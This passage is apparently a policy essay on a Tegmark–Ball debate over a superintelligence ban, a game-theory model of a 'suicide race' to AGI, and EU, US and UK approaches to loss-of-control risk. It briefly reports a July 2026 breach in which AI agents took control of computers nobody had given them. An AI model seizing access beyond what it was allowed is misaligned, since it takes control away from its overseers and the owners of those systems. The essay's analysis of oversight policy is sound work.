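A ban on superintelligence would leave every system that now causes harm on the market. But people who disagree about which danger comes first can all sign the statement calling for one. Tegmark says that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Other signatories feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and many of the religious leaders thought superintelligence would damage human dignity. The campaign for a ban therefore competes with efforts to address present harms less than the ban itself would as law.

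### Ball's objections

Ball's first point was that a law banning superintelligence has to define it, and he expected any definition to cover systems that people would want. He imagined AI that solves the open problems in mathematics and reasons about law better than any lawyer, and guessed that it would exist by about 2030 without threatening anyone's control. He thought legislators would in practice allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

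Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes that society won't accept and leave companies to show that their systems won't cause them. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that deform limbs wouldn't have covered one that damages kidneys, so regulators ask for evidence about side effects in general. Tegmark was wrong to say that thalidomide harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA had refused to approve it, and most of its roughly 10,000 victims were born in other countries, which supports approval before release better than his version does.

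Ball then objected that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that thousands of parts meet technical standards, such as the one for the metal in a turbine blade, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark countered that builders of nuclear reactors have to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can make that calculation because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a superintelligence. Ball's objection is therefore strong against any demand for a precise number, though weaker against requiring specific tests. Ball also said that if credible experts designed a good test, the companies would probably run it even if no law required it.

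He also thinks researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do so, creating a monopoly with the dangers of central control. Tegmark's closest reply was that some supporters of the statement also fear that the race could concentrate power, giving a few people in San Francisco more than anyone has ever had.

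Ball's most interesting objection is about present harms. He argues that once a licensing system exists, everyone whose position AI threatens will try to use it. He wouldn't support a law requiring nine judges to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he expects the judges to clear a useful GPT-7 unanimously. He worries about a panel of trade unions and other interested groups with a wider remit, which might block the same model because it would eliminate jobs.

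Tegmark agreed that this could become very political, but said that whether to have safety standards is a separate question from what they should cover, and that a short list of standards would be a good start. A short list meets Ball's objection but does nothing for the people AI is harming now, and a list long enough to help them is the kind Ball fears. The two priorities therefore compete over what a single regulator should examine, though not for money. Having one regulator that can stop a release over loss of control, and others that handle jobs or discrimination under ordinary law, would ease the conflict.

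Ball prefers to let courts award damages and to develop standards from experience over a decade or more. Where a danger has a physical bottleneck, he would regulate that instead of the model, for example by making companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders. He admits that lawsuits don't work for the worst disasters, since a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most victims uncompensated. Tegmark thinks learning from mistakes suited fire and cars but stops working once a technology is so powerful that a single mistake is too many, which is why the law bans people from buying hydrogen bombs instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

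Ball opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 but supported a narrower one in 2025, because he had concluded from OpenAI's first reasoning model that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. He said he had seen no equally concrete account of how AI would cause extinction. The July 2026 breach provides part of such an account, since agents took control of computers that nobody had given them, but it doesn't show how people could be unable to take those computers back.

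Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate, thinks the policies Tegmark and Ball favor follow from their estimates of the risk. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation above 90%. Ball put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Shapira is right that these estimates explain how urgent each of them thinks a law is. But a regulator could misuse its powers whatever the risk of extinction, so Ball's worry about licensing would remain even if he accepted Tegmark's estimate.

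### The suicide race

Ball's last objection was that a country that slows down alone puts itself at a large disadvantage. Tegmark answers that people confuse two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which countries can win with tools they control. The other is a "suicide race" to build AGI that nobody can control, in which even the winner loses power. He told Web Summit that the Chinese government has no reason to join the second race: "They like their power."

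A small example shows when he is right. Suppose that building first gains a country 10 if it keeps control, and that losing control costs every country 100. If neither builds, nothing changes. When the chance of losing control is *p*, a country that builds alone can expect

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*,

which is less than zero once *p* passes 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. Above that point, both countries are better off if neither builds, and neither has a reason to break the truce as long as it trusts the other to keep it. This makes the situation more hopeful than an ordinary arms race, in which each side gains by cheating even when it is sure that the other won't.

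A country might still race because it doubts the figure. If its advisers put *p* at 5%, building is worth 4.5 and looks worthwhile. At Ball's 0.01%, it is worth almost the full 10. The threshold also depends on how bad losing control would be. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, restraint is the better choice once *p* passes about 1%, so two governments could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to build.

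A country might also race because it doubts that its rival will hold back. Suppose that falling behind a rival who keeps control counts as a loss of 10, that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first, and that racing doesn't make the system more dangerous. The table shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice.

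| Chance of losing control | Value of building if the rival holds back | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | Building is better even at 100% |
| 10% | −1 | 90% |
| 20% | −12 | 40% |
| 50% | −45 | 10% |

When the risk is just above the threshold, a little distrust is enough to restart the race. A country that is certain its rival will build AGI does better by racing at any risk short of 100%, because the rival will take the risk anyway and the country would rather win if the AGI stays under control. That changes if racing adds to the risk by making both sides careless. If the risk starts at 20%, racing against a determined rival stops being worthwhile once it adds more than eight percentage points.

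Tegmark expects governments to stay out of the race because everyone loses it, but they may join even if he is right about the outcome. His evidence about China is thin and second-hand. He says Elon Musk told him of a meeting in the spring of 2023 at which Musk warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence would run China in place of the Communist Party. Their faces fell, and China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. Officials are unlikely to have drafted their first AI rules in a month because of one conversation.

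Outsiders also have difficulty telling the two races apart, since the same chips and researchers can produce a powerful tool or an attempt at superintelligence. Even imperfect inspections would therefore be valuable. At a 20% risk, raising each side's confidence in the other from 30% to 50% would change what both should do.

### How governments rank the risk now

In Lisbon, Tegmark predicted that the United States and China would each adopt national safety standards, as they had for medicines and aircraft, and then press other countries to sign a treaty against building AGI until someone had worked out how to control it. Two years later there is no such treaty, but several governments have mentioned loss of control in official documents.

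The European Union ranks it highest in writing. Its code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the most advanced models. CSET lists four risks that developers who follow it must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
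- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable.

Early drafts also named violations of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Their removal is the closest example of crowding out in a legal text, because discrimination falls under fundamental rights and loss of control stayed on the list. It doesn't prove that one displaced the other, since the list could have included both. Developers still have to look for other large-scale risks to health, safety and rights, and two of the four named risks are already causing harm. The chapter also covers models, not the products that other companies build with them, so a biased hiring program falls under other parts of the AI Act. How much the removal hurts victims of discrimination therefore depends on whether the EU keeps those parts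 strong.

The United States has chosen to rely on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the title is not evidence that the accord addresses the loss of control Tegmark fears. In October the government's new task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

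The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

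None of these deadlines is tied to a particular harm, so the accord doesn't rank loss of control above or below fraud. The companies and their auditors will in effect set that ranking when they choose what to test. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. But Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump had told the United Nations a week before the signing that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. It added that the White House is wary of anything that might let Chinese companies catch up.

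Britain has made the plainest statement. On 30 November 2026 Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and proposed four principles for the G20 to adopt as a "Manchester Compact":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check their work.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

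He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham was acting on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The prime minister read from it at a parliamentary hearing, transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute stressed its uncertainty, but believes that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

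In the same answer, Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack on the ministry that pays benefits and pensions appeared to have used AI. He evidently saw no need to choose between the two dangers when explaining why AI had become urgent.

But his government ranks them differently in its legislation than he did in his speech. Ministers plan to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and increase the fines for breaking the rules. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham's call for AI developers to report their own incidents quickly is so far only a principle.
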